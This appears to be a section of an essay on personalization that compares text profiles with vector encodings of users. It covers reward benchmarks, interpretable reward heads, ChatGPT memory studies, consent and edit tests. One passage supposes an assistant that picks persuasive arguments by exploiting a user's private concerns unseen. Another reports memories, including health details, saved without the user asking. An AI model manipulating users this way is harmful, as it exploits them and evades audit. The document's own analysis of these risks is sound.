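*Personalized RewardBench* suggests that raw history is not the most useful thing to give a reward model, even though it loses nothing to compression. Each of the benchmark's 2,830 questions comes with the user's earlier posts and about five written criteria for what this user wants from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them, and the reward model has to pick the one that meets them.

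| What the reward model gets | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 72% to 76% for the best model, depending on the topic |
| Ten relevant earlier posts | Lower than with nothing |
| Criteria that a trained planner inferred from those posts | About the same as with nothing, and often higher |
| The true criteria | 98% to 99% |

Models do better than chance without any information about the user, partly because many of the criteria are common sense. The answers that avoid the criteria are also slightly worse in general. People rated their helpfulness at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with about 4.9 for the other answers.

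The planner is a language model that reads the question and the posts and writes down what this user probably wants. Like a written profile, its criteria add no information but can make the information already there easier to use. This favors readable encodings, but the planner had also been trained on thousands of questions with known criteria, and the reward models hadn't. The benchmark didn't include a planner that had the same training but produced a vector, and such a planner might have done as well.

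Fine-tuning changed the result again. The researchers trained five kinds of reward model with and without a short description of each user. The description raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one. These reward models received the description as a list of numbers, so even if Ana can read her profile, the system may receive it in a form she can't read.

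Gemini wrote the answers to fit the criteria, so the test leaves out anything about the users that the criteria missed. The 98% result therefore doesn't show that words can capture everything a person wants.

### Reward components with labels

Designers can also try to make the inside of a reward model readable. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, started from the design of MiCRo, in which a router gives several scoring heads different weights for each request. They found that with ordinary training the router weighted all the heads almost equally and the heads behaved much alike, so there was little to label. They therefore added three terms to the training loss:

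$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{choices}}+\lambda_{1}\frac{\mathbb{E}_x[H(f(x))]}{\log K}-\lambda_{2}\frac{H(\bar f)}{\log K}+\lambda_{3}\,\overline{\mathrm{corr}(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)^2}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of weights for request x, $\bar f$ is its average over a batch of requests, and K is the number of heads. The entropy H is highest when all weights are equal and zero when one head has all the weight. With two heads, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47 after division by log K, compared with 1 for equal weights. The λ₁ term makes the router rely on few heads for each request, while the λ₂ term makes it use all of them across many requests. $\Delta_i$ is head i's score gap between two answers, and the λ₃ term penalizes heads whose score gaps rise and fall together.

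A language model labels each head by reading the 20 requests for which the router gives that head the most weight and describing what they have in common. One label is "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". Wang and colleagues adapted their model to new criteria, such as humor or scientific rigor, by adjusting only the router, using 50 examples.

| Measure | Ordinary mixture | Sparse, labeled mixture |
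|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pooled preferences | 84.8% | 83.8% |
| Correlation between labels and router weights | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy on new criteria before adapting | 43.9% | 46.3% |
| Accuracy on new criteria after 50 examples | 53.5% | 72.1% |

The readable encoding scored one point lower on general accuracy here, but its gain in personalization was much larger, probably because distinct heads can be combined in many ways, while reweighting near-identical heads changes little. The advantage depends on the training data, though. When the models were trained on Arena votes instead, HyRe, an unlabeled ensemble of 20 reward models, reached 80.0% after adapting, compared with 79.2% for the sparse mixture and 78.7% for the ordinary one.

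The labels are less informative than they sound because they describe which requests the router uses a head for, not what the head favors. After the model adapted to innovativeness, the head that gained the most weight was labeled as handling questions with a factual error, a fallacy or an absurd premise. Ana might learn that her assistant relies more on a personal-advice head than before, but not whether that head favors care or achievement.

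### One profile as text and vector

A user profile can work as both readable text and a vector. In *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) train a small language model to write such profiles. With their method, BLUE, the model writes several candidate profiles from a person's past purchases or reviews and is trained to favor those with above-average rewards.

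One reward tests the profile as text. The language model reads the profile and picks the person's next purchase from a list, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The other reward tests the profile as a vector. A separate embedding model turns the profile into a list of numbers $e_u$ and each product into a list $h_j$, and the reward is higher when the profile lies close to the product that the person actually bought next, $h_+$, and far from the others:

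$$\log\frac{\exp(\cos(e_u,h_+)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\cos(e_u,h_j)/\tau)}$$

The full reward also includes the reverse task, matching the product to the right person. BLUE computes it once for the profile alone and once for the profile together with the person's last ten purchases, then adds the results.

Each method ranks 100 candidates, one of which is the true next item. The table shows how often that item ranked in the top ten, where chance would give 10%. In the first three columns of results, BLUE had trained only on clothing and the embedding model stayed fixed. In the last two, the recommenders also trained on each kind of data.

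| Data | Full history | BLUE profile | Profile and last ten items | The same, with a trained embedding model | Best recommender using only vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 17.5% | 26.6% | 30.6% | 40.6% | 56.9% |
| Books | 25.6% | 46.6% | 51.6% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Electronics | 20.9% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 34.7% | 58.1% |
| Sports | 25.4% | 36.8% | 37.6% | 45.8% | 60.7% |
| Google reviews | 24.2% | 36.7% | 43.6% | 78.0% | 66.1% |

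The profiles beat the full history in all five domains, and they also beat profiles from an untrained writer (39.8% on books, for example). But with enough suitable training data, conventional recommenders that store each user as a vector did better in four of the five domains, by more than 20 points on electronics. The profiles did better when the training and test domains differed. After training only on clothing, BLUE put the right book in the top ten 50.0% of the time, compared with 37.1% for the best vector-only recommender.

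The same study also has the clearest evidence that compression into words loses information. When a larger language model predicted people's star ratings from the BLUE profile alone, it was off by 1.5 to 1.8 stars on average, compared with 0.8 to 1.1 when it had the full history. A short profile mostly keeps the information its training rewards, and these rewards concerned what people bought or reviewed next, not how generously they rate. Removing the text reward had a similar but smaller effect. It barely changed the rankings but lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the next item, from 55.7% to 51.0% on clothing.

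### Tastes, purchases and values

None of these three studies measures anyone's values. Tan and colleagues study shopping and reviews, and the criteria in Wang and colleagues' tests describe qualities of an answer. *Personalized RewardBench* comes closest because it includes questions on society and culture, but its criteria describe what someone wants from one answer, such as advice on talking to a supervisor.

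Using words instead of vectors could lose less accuracy for values than for purchases. Languages have many common words for what people care about, while someone's taste in shirts may be easier to recognize than to describe. A recommender can also learn from thousands of purchases, but few people face a choice like Ana's more than a handful of times, and vectors benefit most from plentiful data. However, words are vague about how strongly someone holds a value, which matters most when two values conflict. No experiment has yet compared words and vectors on real people's measured values.

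### What ChatGPT wrote down

Apart from its effect on accuracy, readability is supposed to give people some control over what a system holds about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how this works in practice. Eighty ChatGPT users in the United States and Europe requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. The data from 65 of them included saved memories, 2,050 in total, each a short readable note such as "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation."

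In 96% of cases, the message that led to the memory contained no detectable request to save anything. The researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests in other words. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a larger study, supports the figure. It applied a similar search, which allowed for typos and several languages, to 7,051 memories from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and classed 95% of the memories as automatic.

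Dash and colleagues also report that GPT-4o classified 52% of the memories as containing psychological information, and its labels agreed with human annotators' about 93% of the time. Most of this information is less intimate than "psychological" suggests, since 73% of these memories recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Only 11% of them, or about 6% of all memories, recorded beliefs, the category that includes values. Still, 35% of the participants had health information saved, although OpenAI's stated policy is not to remember such details unless the user asks.

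The memories were mostly accurate. GPT-4o rated 77% of them as stated or paraphrased from the record, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. Some of the unsupported ones may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o wasn't given. Others were guesses, such as "User likes Nirvana" after a request for similar bands. These ratings are more informative than the figure in the paper's summary, which describes 84% of memories as directly grounded in what users wrote. That 84% is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's messages or earlier memories, which is a loose test.

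### Consent and correction

Readable text makes meaningful consent possible, because an assistant can show Ana a sentence and ask whether to keep it. She can't consent in the same way to a change in one of her six numbers. But the text helps only if she sees it, and in Zaman and Hoque's own trials, ChatGPT's "memory updated" notice didn't always appear.

In the conversations that Dash and colleagues studied, ChatGPT saved a memory about once every 11 messages, so asking the user about each one would be tiresome. If it asked only about memories of beliefs and values, the question would come up about once every 200 messages. That seems worthwhile, because those memories could shape advice for years.

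Letting users correct the record also matters because a system can mistake a passing state for a lasting trait. Zaman and Hoque give examples in which questions about current symptoms became lasting descriptions of the user, such as having "a persistent dry cough". They don't measure how often this happens. An assistant could make the same mistake with values. If Ana asks about nothing but hospitals for a month, it might record that she generally puts family before her career.

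Both studies cover ChatGPT's older system of separate saved notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes its replacement, which began rolling out in June 2026. In the new system, a background process draws on many conversations and keeps revising what ChatGPT remembers. This should help with outdated memories, since the process can rewrite a planned trip as a past one. Users see a summary and can correct it.

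However, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can use. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete its source. To remove a saved memory's content completely, a user has to delete the memory, the chat it came from, and any other copy in files or connected apps. Ana can reject a single sentence, which she couldn't do with a vector, but ChatGPT may still use the information that sentence came from.

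### Who else can read it

Text that Ana can read is also easy for other people to use. A recruiter who reads in her profile that she is ambitious and torn about her father could argue that the higher salary would pay for his care. Wang and colleagues warn that making preference patterns more interpretable can make sensitive information easier to misuse. A leaked vector is much less useful to someone without the model that takes it as input.

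The assistant can persuade her without readable text. Given a vector, it can generate many arguments and choose the one the reward model predicts she will like best, and nobody would see which of her concerns it had exploited. With a written profile, an auditor can at least check whether the assistant appeals to her worry about her father whenever it recommends a paid service. Readability therefore makes manipulation by the system easier to detect, although it increases the danger from outsiders.

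Dash and colleagues propose a tool that warns users what a message might disclose and suggests wording that reveals less. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In their tests, over 94% of the reworded messages no longer linked the sensitive information to the user. For Ana, though, a general question about jobs abroad would leave out the facts she wants the assistant to consider.

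### Changing one line

All these benefits depend on the system acting on the text Ana sees. Editing her written profile, as suggested earlier, would show whether the right answers change. A full edit test changes one line at a time and also checks that the other answers stay the same.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on their labeled heads. They raised the weight of the head associated with a criterion, such as clarity, and counted how many wrong choices became right under that criterion and how many right choices became wrong. With all the weight on the matching head, more than 60% of the wrong choices became right, while few right choices became wrong. But raising the weight of a randomly chosen head also changed many choices. A change in behavior therefore isn't enough to show that a label is accurate, so the test needs a comparison with random heads.

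For Ana, the tester could replace "achievement first at work" with "care first at work". Suppose there are 40 pairs of answers to questions about work, with one answer in each pair favoring achievement and the other care, and 120 pairs about family, honesty and bluntness. The edit reduces the number of work pairs in which the system picks the achievement answer from 36 to 8, as intended. If 12 of the other 120 choices also change, the edit seems to have spilled over into 10% of them. The tester then restores the original line and rewords it without changing its meaning. If that alone changes 9 of the 120 choices, most of the apparent spillover is sensitivity to wording.

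Some spillover may be reasonable. If Ana gives care more weight, a system might also give a little more to the values next to it on Schwartz's circle. The designer should decide before the test which changes count as matching the edit, because they could justify almost any result afterwards.

Passing this test shows that the system uses the line, but the system may also use other information. To check, a tester can keep Ana's profile and replace the rest of her record, such as old chats and purchases, with another person's. If the advice changes, the system relies on information outside her profile. Tan and colleagues' most accurate version would probably fail this check because it reads the last ten purchases alongside the profile. ChatGPT might fail too, since it can draw on past chats and files.

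Using the extra record can be reasonable, since recent purchases improved BLUE's results in every domain, but it limits how much editing a profile changes the advice. If Ana deletes a line about ambition but the assistant can still read the chats where she planned her promotion, its advice may stay the same. To respect the edit, the assistant has to ignore what those chats imply about her ambition, or at least ask her before using it again.
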